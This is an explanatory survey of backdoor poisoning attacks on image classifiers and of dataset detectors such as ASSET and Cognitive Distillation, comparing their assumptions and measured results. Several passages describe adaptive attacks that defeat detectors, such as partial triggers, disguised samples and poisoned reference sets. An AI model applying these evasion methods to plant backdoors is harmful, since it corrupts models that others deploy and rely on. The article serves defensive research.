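# Detecting backdoor-poisoned training data: ASSET, Cognitive Distillation, sensitivity-based defences and how they compare

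## What are backdoor-poisoned samples, and why are they hard to find?

A backdoor attack alters part of a machine learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves normally unless an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. When the trigger is present, the model gives the answer the attacker chose. Most research on these attacks concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. The attacker's chosen answer is then one of those classes, called the target class. The altered training examples are called poisoned samples, and the rest are called clean samples.

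Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* that automation and outsourcing make it difficult to supervise the assembly of large datasets closely. An outsider who contributes a few poisoned files may therefore affect every model that later trains on them. One response is to search the dataset for poisoned samples and delete them before training the model that will be deployed.

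### A red square on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a standard research dataset with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues put a small red square on a random 1% of those photographs, 500 in all, and changed each one's label to class "0", which means airplane. About 50 of the 500 would already have been airplanes. The other 450 or so, which show horses, ships, frogs and other subjects, now have the wrong label.

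A network trained on this set cannot use shape to learn that the altered horses are labelled "airplane", because roughly 4,950 unaltered horses are still labelled "horse". The mislabelled pictures all contain the square, so the network learns to treat it as evidence for "airplane" that outweighs everything else in the picture. After training, the attacker can add the square to any photograph to make the network classify it as "airplane".

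To be useful, a backdoor attack must make the model assign triggered inputs to the target class while leaving accuracy on ordinary inputs about the same. In one experiment by Khaddaj and colleagues, mislabelled poisoned samples made up 1.5% of the training set (the poison rate). The network classified 86.64% of ordinary test images correctly, but only 19.90% of the same images with the trigger added. An owner who tests only on ordinary images would not see this drop.

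### What each side controls

In dataset inspection, the attacker supplies data and the defender controls training. Qi and colleagues assume that the attacker can alter up to half of the training set and knows the network's architecture, the training algorithm and any likely defence, but cannot influence the training run. The defender can examine and process the data freely and train any number of trial models on it. Many detectors also need a clean reference set, a small collection of samples that the defender knows to be clean. In Qi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, this set held between 250 and 2,000 images, which a defender could plausibly photograph and label in-house. Inspection produces a cleaned dataset on which the defender can train any model, an advantage over defences that only work with one training procedure.

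Attackers can succeed with much less than this setting allows them. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed an attacker who knows neither the model nor the existing training data and can only add samples. Adding around 50 samples to a face recognition dataset of about 600,000 images, fewer than one in 10,000, gave an attack success rate (ASR) of over 90%. ASR is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class.

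Some well-known attacks come from a different setting. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a customer who outsources all training to a dishonest contractor and receives a finished model. The customer cannot inspect the poisoned dataset because the contractor keeps it. Other attacks poison the unlabelled images that self-supervised models learn from, and *ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) extends detection to that case.

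### Triggers and labels

Attacks differ in their triggers and in how they label the poisoned samples. The red-square example is a dirty-label attack, in which the poisoned samples have wrong labels, so a person checking them one by one could notice a frog labelled "airplane". In a clean-label attack, the poisoned samples have labels that look correct. This is safer for the attacker but harder to do successfully, because the network can already classify such images by their content and is less likely to rely on the trigger.

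The simplest trigger is a patch. Gu and colleagues' BadNets attack stamps the same small pattern on every poisoned image. In one of their examples, a backdoored model classified a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed limit sign.

Other triggers cover the full image. The Blended attack of Chen and colleagues mixes a pattern faintly into the original image. The poisoned image is αk + (1 − α)x, where x is the original image, k is the pattern, and the blend ratio α sets how visible the pattern is. Chen and colleagues used a Hello Kitty cartoon and a block of random noise as patterns. The attacker can poison the training set with a small α, so that people tend not to notice the pattern, and use a larger α at test time to make the attack more reliable.

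*A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019) proposed SIG, which also covers the whole picture but is a clean-label attack. SIG adds a faint wave of light and dark stripes to images of the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. The amount added to each pixel in column j is Δ sin(2πjf/m), where m is the image's width in pixels, f the number of waves across it and Δ their strength. The attack needs many poisoned images. In tests on handwritten digits, with a brightness ramp in place of the wave, it weakened quickly once fewer than 20% of the target class carried the pattern. Barni and colleagues put the corresponding figure for dirty-label attacks at 1–4%.

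WaNet (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) is a style trigger, which changes how an image looks overall without adding an object or overlay. It bends the image slightly with a smooth warp that moves existing pixels. People asked to tell poisoned images from clean ones were wrong 28% of the time with WaNet and at most 7.7% of the time with four earlier triggers. However, the attacker in *WaNet* controls training, and mixes in correctly labelled images with other, random warps so that the network learns one specific warp rather than warping artefacts in general. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large benchmark of attacks and defences, accordingly lists WaNet among the attacks that need control of training. Tests of dataset detectors that include WaNet therefore use an adaptation of the original attack.

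A sample-specific trigger changes each image differently, so a defender cannot look for one recurring pattern. ISSBA, which Wu and colleagues list as SSBA, is the usual example. Its triggers are invisible and spread over the whole image, and its poisoned samples have wrong labels.

Three more clean-label attacks recur in the literature. Label-Consistent makes the chosen images hard to classify before adding a trigger, so that the model must rely on the trigger. *UltraClean* (2023), a defence paper, describes one way of doing this, which is to use an image-generating network to shift a picture part of the way towards another class. Sleeper Agent makes changes that vary from sample to sample. Narcissus optimises its trigger, adds it as imperceptible noise and needs only a few altered images. Pan and colleagues describe its trigger as strongly entangled with the real features of the target class.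 This may explain why it is so hard to detect, since the trigger resembles what the network should be learning anyway.

### The older detectors

Most detectors from before 2022 use a procedure that Qi and colleagues call post-hoc. The defender trains a model normally on the suspect dataset, lets the backdoor form, and then looks for samples to which the model responds unusually.

Several of these methods use the feature representation, the vector that a network's inner layers compute for an input. Activation Clustering groups the representations within each class and treats a separate cluster as suspect. Spectral Signatures uses singular value decomposition to find the direction along which a class varies most, and flags the samples furthest out in that direction. SPECTRE refines this idea with robust statistics, which reduce how much the poisoned samples distort the estimate of what is normal.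 Beatrix compares Gram matrices, which record how strongly pairs of features occur together.

The remaining baselines use other signals. STRIP overlays other images on an input and flags the input if the model's prediction hardly changes, because a trigger should still force the target class. The frequency detector looks for the high-frequency artefacts (unnaturally abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels) that many triggers leave. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) first isolates the samples whose loss falls unusually low early in training, because networks often learn a trigger faster than they learn real objects.

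No signal appears in every attack. Qi and colleagues note that STRIP's assumption fails for many triggers that are not confined to one spot, such as the one in the Blended attack. An overlay that leaves a small patch legible can easily spoil a faint pattern spread over the whole picture. The signals in the feature representation also weaken when the poison rate is low.

### Poisoned samples that do not separate

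Detectors that work on feature representations assume latent separability, meaning that poisoned and clean samples form distinct groups in that feature space. They expect the target class to split into two clusters and every other class to form one. The assumption was reasonable. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) found visible separation in all six existing attacks it examined, and SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poisoned samples in each.

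They considered two explanations for why the network represents poisoned and clean samples differently. The network may need a very strong trigger signal to classify a horse as an airplane, and that signal outweighs the other features and separates the poisoned samples from the clean ones. Alternatively, the network may have learned a separate rule (square means airplane) that ignores the picture's content, so there is no reason for the two kinds of sample to look alike internally.

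Either explanation suggests that an attacker can counter detection by making the trigger a less reliable shortcut. Qi and colleagues planted the trigger on a set of images but relabelled only some of them to the target class, leaving the rest with their true labels. To fit both groups, the network has to weigh the trigger together with the picture's content, so its representations blend the two. Because this also weakens the backdoor, they put only faint or partial versions of the trigger in the training images, varied them from image to image, and saved the full-strength trigger for test time. In the version based on the Blended attack, the trigger picture is cut into 16 pieces and each poisoned image receives a random half of them.

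These attacks are adaptive, meaning they are designed with knowledge of the detector, and they require the attacker only to supply data. They defeated all four detectors tested: Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures, SPECTRE and a related method, SCAn. SPECTRE found less than 7% of the poisoned samples from one attack and none from the other. After the data was cleaned and the model retrained, both backdoors still succeeded in well over half of attempts.

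The Blended version was less effective than the ordinary attack, with an ASR of 76.5% against 89.0%. Both versions became much easier to detect as the number of mislabelled poisoned samples approached 1,000, because a pattern that common strongly affects the model whatever the attacker does. When the researchers used the true labels to draw the best possible boundary between poisoned and clean samples, they still found some difference between the two groups. Latent separability can fail badly, but Qi and colleagues did not show that poisoned samples can become fully indistinguishable from clean ones.

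Even with an ordinary trigger, the choice of images affects how hard the poisoned samples are to find. He, Xing and colleagues (2023) observed in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* that attackers usually pick images at random, and that these tend to be typical examples of their true class, which end up far from the target class once poisoned. Picking images that a model already has difficulty assigning to one class or the other brings the poisoned samples closer to the clean ones.

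### Is a trigger different from any other feature?

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that the failures above have a deeper cause than the lack of a good detection signal. Many defences treat poisoned samples as outliers and borrow tools from robust statistics, the branch of statistics that deals with corrupted data. Those tools come with guarantees because they assume something definite about the clean data, such as that it follows a roughly bell-shaped distribution. Nobody has a comparable description of natural photographs. Without one, they say, nothing distinguishes a planted trigger from any other feature of the data.

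In one experiment, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and left the labels alone. Models trained on the result were more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. Yet a cat in a hat is a plausible photograph with a correct label, and it is unclear why a detector should flag it. Features can also work as triggers when nobody has tampered with the training set. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and earlier research found that antlers do the same for the deer class in CIFAR-10.

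So every detector must rely on some assumption about clean data or the attack, and an attacker who violates that assumption may escape detection. One assumption is latent separability. Another is that the trigger is small, which isn't true of the hat. A third is that poisoned samples don't help the model on clean images, which a suitably built clean-label attack can make false.

Pan and colleagues reach a different but compatible conclusion. If poisoned images never occur naturally, the clean and poisoned distributions do not overlap, and a classical result in statistics (Le Cam's bound) then guarantees that some detector could separate them without error. The hats call that condition into question, and even when it holds, the bound does not show how to find the detector. One way to start looking is with a clean reference set, which gives the defender direct evidence of what clean data is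 like. ASSET uses such a set, while Cognitive Distillation, another recent detector, relies on how small a part of an image is enough to produce the model's prediction.

Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with a given feature when exactly k other examples with that feature were in the training set. The strength of the feature at k is g(k + 1) − g(k), the gain from one more example. This assumption is attractive because it is linked to the attack's success. A trigger that works must have a large effect at some value of k, and if some other feature were stronger, that feature would make a better trigger.

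Measuring strength this way required training 100,000 models per experiment, each on a random subset of CIFAR-10, so the method is closer to a demonstration than a practical tool. The assumption also failed in one of eight settings, a dirty-label attack with a 5% poison rate. A random half of that dataset already contained so many poisoned samples that adding one more changed nothing, and the trigger's measured strength fell to about zero. Training on smaller subsets, with 30% of the data, solved the problem. But the researchers could see that something had gone wrong because they knew which samples were poisoned, and a defender would not know this.

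### Measuring a detector

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of poisoned samples that a detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean samples that it flags. Both depend on the suspicion threshold the defender sets. AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random poisoned sample as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 50% is chance and 100% is a perfect ranking. Researchers also delete the flagged samples, retrain, and report the new model's attack success rate (ASR) and its accuracy on clean images.

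None of these rates says what share of the flagged samples is poisoned. That share also depends on the poison rate p, and equals p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR). Take a dataset of 50,000 images and a detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1%, which sounds excellent:

| Poison rate | Poisoned samples | Found | Missed | Clean samples flagged | Poisoned share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
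| 5% | 2,500 | 2,375 | 125 | 475 | 83% |
| 0.5% | 250 | about 238 | about 12 | about 498 | 32% |
| 0.05% | 25 | about 24 | about 1 | about 500 | 5% |

The detector is equally good in every row, and only the proportion of poisoned samples changes. At the lowest proportion, about 19 of every 20 flagged samples are clean. For half of the flagged samples to be poisoned at that proportion, the FPR would have to fall below 0.05%. A high AUROC can hide this problem. A detector that ranked 500 clean images above all 25 poisoned ones would still have an AUROC of 99%, but a person who checked its 100 most suspicious images would find no poisoned ones.

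How much false alarms matter depends on what the defender does with the flagged images. If only 5% of them are poisoned, the flags are close to useless to someone who must examine each image or wants to establish whether an attack took place. A defender who deletes everything flagged can probably tolerate losing 500 clean images out of 50,000. Khaddaj and colleagues deleted 10% of the training set in most of their experiments, and accuracy on clean images fell by roughly 1.6 to 3.1 percentage points.

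Missed samples are more worrying at the high poison rate. When 5% of the data is poisoned, a detector that finds 95% of the poisoned samples still leaves 125 behind, which can be enough for a working backdoor. When Qi and colleagues ran the standard Blended attack on CIFAR-10 with only 100 poisoned samples, its attack success rate was 81.4%, and with 50 it was still 69.7%. Pan and colleagues accept that no detector reliably removes every poisoned sample, so they retrain on the filtered data to check whether the remaining ones still produce a backdoor.

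## How does ASSET drive poisoned and clean samples apart?

Older detectors train a model on the suspect dataset and then look for samples that happen to stand out. ASSET, short for Active Separation via Offset, trains a second network specifically to make the poisoned samples stand out. Pan and colleagues designed this detector network to produce a high loss on poisoned samples and a low loss on clean ones. Loss is a number that training usually lowers, though ASSET's training sometimes raises it. The defender then flags the samples with the highest loss.

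ASSET assumes that the attacker has poisoned no more than half of the training set, and that the defender has a clean reference set from the same distribution as the clean part of the training data. This second assumption means roughly that the reference images could have come from the same source, with the same kinds of subject and the same processing. The reference images need no labels, whereas Confusion Training, a rival detector, needs a labelled set. In most of their experiments, Pan and colleagues used 1,000 images from the dataset's test set and removed the labels.

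### Lowering and raising a loss

ASSET lowers a loss on the reference set and raises it on the suspect dataset. A clean frog image in the suspect dataset looks much like the frog images in the reference set, so the network cannot easily raise the loss on one without raising it on the rest. The two effects therefore roughly cancel for clean images. The reference set contains no triggers, so nothing offsets the rise in loss on a frog with a red square.

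Written as a formula, training looks for the network parameters θ that minimise

(1/|D_b|) Σ L_min(f(x_b|θ)) − (1/|D_poi|) Σ L_max(f(x_poi|θ))

Here D_b is the reference set, D_poi is the whole suspect dataset, and f(x|θ) is the network's output for image x. The first term is the average loss on the reference set. The second term has a minus sign, so minimising the expression raises the average loss on the suspect data. L_min and L_max can be the same or different, as long as lowering L_min and raising L_max have opposite effects on the network.

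The basic choice for both is the variance of the logits, which are a classifier's raw scores for each class before it turns them into probabilities. For k classes with logits f₁ to f_k and mean f̄, the loss is

L_var = (1/k) Σ (f_i − f̄)²

Suppose there are three classes. The logits (2, 2, 2) have a variance of 0 and give each class a probability of one third. The logits (4, 1, 1) have a mean of 2 and squared deviations of 4, 1 and 1, so their variance is 6/3 = 2, and the first class gets a probability of about 91%. Lowering this loss on the reference set makes the logits for clean images more equal. Raising it on the suspect data makes the logits uneven, but this should last only for the poisoned images.

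This loss doesn't use labels, so ASSET can also inspect unlabelled data. If the suspect dataset has labels, Pan and colleagues use the standard classification loss, cross-entropy, as L_max because it gives good detection sooner. Cross-entropy is −log of the probability that the network assigns to the sample's own label. Raising it pushes that probability towards zero, so the detector, unlike an ordinary backdoored model, learns to reject the attacker's label. With three classes, flat logits give a loss of log 3, or about 1.1. A poisoned sample labelled as the first class, with logits (1, 4, 4), has a probability of about 2% for that label and a loss of 3.7.

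The lowering step uses the variance in either case. A small batch of reference images may contain few or no examples of some classes, and Pan and colleagues found that the variance then falls more steadily than cross-entropy.

Optimising both terms at once proved unstable, so ASSET alternates between them. It takes a gradient descent step on a mini-batch (a small random group) of reference images, adjusting the network slightly to lower their loss. It then takes a gradient ascent step on a mini-batch of suspect images to raise theirs. Pan and colleagues found this alternation stable in practice but left a theoretical explanation to future work.

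### Why one loop is not enough

The simple version fails when poisoned samples are rare. With a poison rate of 0.05% and mini-batches of 128 images, only about one batch in 16 would contain a poisoned image. Each ascent step raises the average loss of its batch, and almost all of that average comes from clean images, so the poisoned ones have little influence on what the network learns.

It also fails when a model learns the trigger slowly. Some attacks, including Narcissus, take many passes through the training data to work, so the detector has to train for a long time too. A large network can eventually memorise individual images and give every reference image a low loss and every suspect image a high one. Clean suspect images then no longer get a low loss from resembling the reference set.

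Pan and colleagues started from an ideal case to address both problems. If the defender could run the ascent step on poisoned samples alone, their rarity would no longer matter, and memorising them would do no harm. No defender has a batch of only poisoned samples, but an approximate one may be enough. ASSET therefore adds an inner loop that picks the samples most likely to be poisoned from each suspect mini-batch. The alternation described above becomes the outer loop, and its ascent step now uses only the samples that the inner loop picked.

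### Picking out likely poisoned samples

The inner loop uses a small network, M, with two layers and 128 hidden neurons, because a small network is less able to memorise. But M would also be poor at finding a subtle trigger in raw pixels, so the defender first trains an ordinary model on the suspect dataset, backdoor included, and gives M that model's outputs instead of the images.

ASSET therefore still relies to some extent on the backdoored model treating poisoned and clean samples differently. Pan and colleagues accept that this signal is imperfect and need it only to produce a batch richer in poisoned samples. Their experiments do not include the attacks that Qi and colleagues built to blend the two kinds of sample. Those attacks would be a natural test of how much of the signal ASSET needs.

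M produces a number p between 0 and 1. Its training target y is 0 for reference images and 1 for suspect images, and the loss is binary cross-entropy:

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The published paper has a sign error in the second half of this formula. Its text also describes the training step on suspect images as gradient ascent, but the pseudocode correctly uses descent for both steps. Clean images occur in both groups, so M receives conflicting targets for them and settles on a value in the middle. Images with the trigger occur only in the suspect group, so their p can rise towards 1.

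ASSET then chooses how many images to take from the top of this ranking. A fixed number would be wrong for most batches because the number of poisoned images varies. At a poison rate of 5%, a batch of 128 images contains about six poisoned ones on average, but three or ten would not be unusual. ASSET instead uses a statistic called Adjusted Outlyingness, which measures how far a value lies from the median relative to the spread of the values on the same side. Images that score at least 2 go to the outer loop. Pan and colleagues wanted most of the selected images to be poisoned, even if many poisoned ones are missed, since later batches offer further chances to catch them.

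A complete run has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary model on the suspect dataset.
2. Take one mini-batch of reference images and one of suspect images, and lower the detector's loss on the reference images.
3. Train M on the ordinary model's outputs for the same two batches, and select the suspect images that it ranks as outliers.
4. Raise the detector's loss on the selected images, then return to step 2 with new batches.
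5. After the last round, compute the detector's loss on every suspect image and flag those above a cut-off.

### Setting the final cut-off

Setting the cut-off by fitting two Gaussian (bell-shaped) curves to the losses, one for clean samples and one for poisoned samples, tends to fail when few samples are poisoned. The clean losses can have several peaks, and the curves often fit the data better overall when both cover the clean losses and neither covers the small poisoned group.

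ASSET instead sets aside the half of the samples with the highest losses. The remaining half is all clean if at most half of the data is poisoned and the detector has given the poisoned samples the highest losses. ASSET fits a single Gaussian to the losses of this remaining half, then flags any sample in the full dataset whose loss is so high that the Gaussian's density at that value is below 10⁻⁶. Unlike Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE, ASSET doesn't require the defender to estimate the poison rate.

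According to Pan and colleagues, this threshold keeps samples that have a probability of more than 99.99% under the fitted curve. The curve is fitted to the lower half of all losses, which at a low poison rate is roughly the lower half of the clean losses, so its mean is lower and its spread narrower than those of the clean data. If the clean losses followed a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the cut-off would fall about 2.3 standard deviations above their true mean, and about 1% of clean samples would lie beyond it. Discarding that many would still be acceptable for most purposes. The estimate is also consistent with the measured false positive rates (FPRs), which were below 1% for six of the seven attacks on CIFAR-10.

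### What Le Cam's bound proves

Pan and colleagues motivate the method with Le Cam's bound. For two distributions P₁ and P₂, the lowest error that any detector can achieve is

½(1 − TV(P₁, P₂))

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never produce the same image. At a distance of 0.9, for example, the lowest possible error is 5%. Pan and colleagues assume that poisoned images never occur naturally, which would make the distance 1 and the lowest possible error zero.

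The bound does not connect ASSET to the perfect detector, because it covers every conceivable rule, including a list of all possible poisoned images. To use the best rule, the defender would have to know both distributions, but in practice has only samples from them, none confirmed as poisoned. The same argument would support Spectral Signatures just as well. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet say when their procedure converges, how many samples it needs, or why one loss works better than another.

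The premise can also hold when neither dataset is poisoned. Two sets of ordinary photographs saved with different compression software might have no identical images in common, so the distance between them would be 1. A detector that separated them perfectly would be detecting the difference in software. ASSET relies on whatever distinguishes the suspect data from the reference set, so an innocent difference could in principle cause errors. The evidence that it usually finds triggers comes from experiments.

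### One loop against two, and the cost

Pan and colleagues tested the inner loop by removing it. They used BadNets, the patch attack, on CIFAR-10 and measured the true positive rate (TPR) and the FPR:

| Poison rate | Version | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Outer loop only | 39.0% | 37.3% |
| 5% | Both loops | 99.5% | 5.24% |
| 20% | Outer loop only | 96.6% | 0.83% |
| 20% | Both loops | 99.9% | 0.03% |

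At a 5% poison rate, the outer loop alone flagged poisoned and clean samples about equally often, which is strong evidence that the method needs the inner loop. But this test included neither a very low poison rate nor a slowly learned attack, the two cases that led Pan and colleagues to add the inner loop. The full method handled both cases in other tests, and it found at least 90% of the poisoned samples in each of seven attacks on CIFAR-10, including Narcissus.

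The table's 5.24% FPR for both loops at a 5% poison rate is doubtful, because Pan and colleagues report 0.55% for the same attack and poison rate in four other tables. With 47,500 clean images, an FPR of 5.24% means losing about 2,490 of them, compared with about 260 at 0.55%.

ASSET is slower than most of the older detectors. On a single 2080 Ti graphics card, training the ordinary model on CIFAR-10 took 1,800 seconds, and ASSET's own procedure took another 1,800, for a total of one hour. Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering need the same ordinary model but added only 63 and 123 seconds. Anti-Backdoor Learning took 847 seconds in all, and Confusion Training took 6,300. An extra half hour matters little on a dataset of this size. The paper gives no timings for larger datasets, where a second round of training could add substantially more time.

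### Attackers who know about ASSET

Pan and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks, in which the attacker disguises the poisoned samples to evade ASSET. In the harder version, the attacker knows the procedure, the network architectures, the dataset and the reference set.

Results varied widely between triggers. ASSET still found 98.1% of the disguised samples from the Blended attack, but only 60.6% from BadNets, 41.4% from Label-Consistent and 36.0% from Narcissus. It also raised many more false alarms in some cases, with a false positive rate of 37.3% for Label-Consistent.

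The disguise often weakened the attack. Without any defence, it cut the attack success rate (ASR) of Narcissus from 99.7% to 25.3%. After the researchers removed the flagged samples and retrained, only BadNets had an ASR above 50%, at 58.3%. ISSBA and Label-Consistent remained slightly above 20%, and the other four were below 12%.

Pan and colleagues then added a step called unlearning, which uses the flagged samples to train the model away from the labels the attacker gave them. This brought every ASR below 4%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean images, especially when many of the flagged samples were clean. For Label-Consistent, accuracy fell from 93.9% to 71.2%.

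ASSET performed much better when the attacker did not know which architectures the defender would use. It found at least 83.4% of the poisoned samples in every attack, and every ASR was below 9% after retraining, although the FPR reached 47.1% for Sleeper Agent. Pan and colleagues conclude that keeping the architecture secret greatly reduces the risk. This protection is fragile because image classifiers commonly use one of a few well-known architectures, which an attacker could guess. The experiments also tested only one way of disguising the samples, so ASSET might do worse against a determined attacker.

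### How good must the reference set be?

The reference set in these experiments was close to ideal. Images from CIFAR-10's own test set are known to be clean and match the training data. Pan and colleagues varied its size, source and purity, using BadNets at a 5% poison rate on CIFAR-10:

| Reference set | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 10 CIFAR-10 images | 98.2% | 1.04% |
| 100 CIFAR-10 images | 98.9% | 1.0% |
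| 1,000 CIFAR-10 images | 99.5% | 0.55% |
| 5,000 CIFAR-10 images | 99.5% | 0.22% |
| Images from CIFAR-100 | 98.6% | 0.81% |
| Images from STL-10 | 87.3% | 3.21% |
| Images from GTSRB | 0% | 100% |
| 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 1 of them poisoned | 85.4% | 1.27% |
| 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 5 of them poisoned | 78.7% | 0% |
| 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 10 of them poisoned | 9.16% | 3.39% |

ASSET worked almost as well with a clean base set of ten images, one for each class, as with 5,000. The results were similar for both attacks tested, one of which was Blended. However, both are relatively easy to detect, and there is no such test for Narcissus.

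The source matters more. ASSET still worked with CIFAR-100 and STL-10, which contain everyday objects and animals much as CIFAR-10 does, though it worked noticeably less well with STL-10. But with GTSRB, which consists of traffic signs, ASSET flagged every clean image and no poisoned ones, so a defender who deleted the flagged images would keep only the poisoned samples.

A few poisoned images in the reference set did almost as much damage. They make ASSET lower the loss on the trigger as well, so the two effects begin to cancel for poisoned samples too. With one poisoned image among 1,000, ASSET missed about 365 of the 2,500 poisoned training samples, and with ten it was practically useless. Pan and colleagues consider such contamination hard to achieve, because the attacker would have to get the exact trigger past a careful inspection.

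Other research gives less reason to trust inspection. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022), which shares several researchers with ASSET, showed that other defences are just as sensitive to poisoned images in the reference set. A single one made a frequency-based detector worse than random guessing. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites another result from that work. When 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks, they missed more than 86% of the poisoned images that had altered content and unchanged labels.

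If a defender draws 1,000 reference images at random from a training set with a 1% poison rate, about ten will be poisoned, and inspectors who miss 86% of those would leave eight or nine. ASSET's detection rate collapsed when the reference set contained somewhere between five and ten poisoned images. The comparison is only a rough guide, because Pan and colleagues contaminated the reference set with BadNets, whose visible patch should be easier to spot than the clean-label attacks that the annotators mostly missed.

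Han and colleagues also object that checking the reference set takes more work with every image added. This matters less for ASSET, which may need very few images. Ten images drawn at random from the same 1% poisoned dataset have about a 90% chance of all being clean, even without inspection. If ASSET's results with ten images also hold for harder attacks, a very small reference set could be both the safest choice and the easiest to check.

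Collecting new images would avoid the attacker's samples, but the new images may differ from the training data in ways the defender has not noticed. Images drawn from the training data avoid this mismatch but may be poisoned. Pan and colleagues treat how to obtain a good reference set as outside the scope of their paper, so a defender who wants to use ASSET has to solve that problem separately.

### Datasets that contain no poison

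Pan and colleagues tested detection only on poisoned datasets, but a defender who routinely inspects incoming data will mostly see clean ones. *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tests detectors on an unpoisoned copy of CIFAR-10. ASSET flagged 37% of the images, about 18,500 out of 50,000. Confusion Training flagged 6.59%, and Telltale, the paper's own detector, flagged 1.24%.

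Gao and colleagues attribute this to ASSET's assumption that the data is already poisoned. The inner loop probably contributes, because it selects the most unusual images in each batch whether or not any of them is poisoned, and the outer loop then raises the loss on them. In a clean dataset, those would be unusual but clean images.

ASSET also did badly in a test of a partial backdoor, in which the trigger works only on images of one class. The attacker trains this restriction into the model by adding the trigger to images of other classes and leaving their labels correct. ASSET found 73.38% of the poisoned samples, with a false positive rate of 37.52%. The correctly labelled images with the trigger made up 4% of the dataset, so they can account for only about four percentage points of that rate.

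Gao and colleagues have an interest in showing a rival's weaknesses, but their test of Narcissus largely reproduced the original result, with a TPR of 90.72%, which suggests that they ran ASSET properly. Their figures also resemble some of Pan and colleagues'. The FPR was close to 37% on the clean dataset, for the partial backdoor, for the disguised Label-Consistent attack and for the outer loop on its own. This may be a coincidence, or the cut-off may produce this rate when the losses fail to separate.

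The result on clean data limits what a defender can conclude from ASSET's flags. The method allows for up to half of a dataset being poisoned, so a defender who sees 37% of the images flagged cannot tell from that number whether the dataset is heavily poisoned or entirely clean. A data buyer who trusted the flags might accuse an honest supplier and discard more than a third of a good dataset.

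## How does Cognitive Distillation use the smallest sufficient part of an image?

Cognitive Distillation can rank training images by how suspicious they are without a clean reference set, which ASSET cannot do. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns Within an Image*, based it on the hypothesis that a backdoored model needs less of a poisoned image than of a clean one to classify it. For example, the model probably uses much of a horse to recognise it, but may need only the red square to classify a horse with a red square on it as "airplane".

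The sufficient part of a poisoned image is unsurprisingly small when the trigger is a small patch. Huang and colleagues claim that it is also small when the trigger covers the whole image, as in the Blended and SIG attacks. They suggest that the link between a trigger and the target class is much simpler than the link between an animal's appearance and its name, so the network can learn the easiest part of the trigger and ignore the rest. If they are right, a single measurement should work for many different triggers.

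### Finding the smallest sufficient part

The defender first trains an ordinary model f on the suspect dataset. For each image x, the method then looks for a mask m, a grid with one number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. A value of 1 keeps the pixel and a value of 0 replaces it. The search minimises

‖f(x) − f(x_cp)‖₁ + α‖m‖₁ + β TV(m)

where x_cp is the masked image:

x_cp = x ⊙ m + (1 − m) ⊙ δ

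The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, δ is a random colour, and ‖ ‖₁ is the L1 norm, the sum of absolute values. Huang and colleagues call x_cp the cognitive pattern.

The first term compares the model's output on the whole image with its output on the masked image and is small when the two match. It doesn't use the image's label, so the defender doesn't need to know or guess the target class.

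The second term is the size of the mask, measured by its L1 norm. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, so the norm lies between 0 and 1,024. A mask that keeps only a 3 × 3 patch has a norm of 9, and one that keeps a horse filling a third of the picture has a norm of about 340. The weight α sets how much each kept pixel adds to the total. With α = 0.01, the value used for CIFAR-10, these two masks add 0.09 and 3.4. Dropping another 100 pixels reduces this term by 1, so it lowers the total only if the model's outputs change by less than 1 in total (ignoring smoothness).

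The third term, total variation, measures how much neighbouring mask values differ. It discourages isolated specks, and β sets its weight.

Cognitive Distillation fills removed pixels with a random colour, redrawn at every step. If it used black instead, it could remove pixels that were already black without changing the image. When Huang and colleagues tried this on a black-and-white trigger patch, the mask kept the white parts and left out the black ones. It also left out the darker parts of horses and peacocks in clean images. With random colours, removing a dark pixel changes the image too, so the mask can leave it out only if doing so barely affects the model's output.

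The search runs Adam, a standard optimiser, for 100 steps on each image. One version, CD-L, compares the model's logits, and the other, CD-F, compares the feature representation at the last convolutional layer. The result is an approximation, because 100 steps may not find the smallest sufficient mask.

The method needs no labels, so Huang and colleagues suggest it could work with any type of network. However, for models trained on pairs of images and text, the same group's later *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) uses local outlier scores instead of masks.

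### Do large triggers really leave small masks?

Huang and colleagues first looked at the masks from eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, each with a 5% poison rate. On clean images, the mask was large and covered the main object. BadNets, Trojan and Dynamic use small patches or scattered pixels as triggers, and the masks picked these out. The other eight attacks change the whole image, but their masks were still small and scattered, and had little to do with the object in the picture.

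They then tested whether the part of a trigger selected by the mask was enough for an attack. In each poisoned image, they kept the trigger only where the mask value was above 0.05 and restored the original pixels everywhere else. This cut the full-image triggers to about 40% of the image. The ASR hardly fell for any attack, and it rose slightly for SIG, WaNet and FC, which uses optimised noise.

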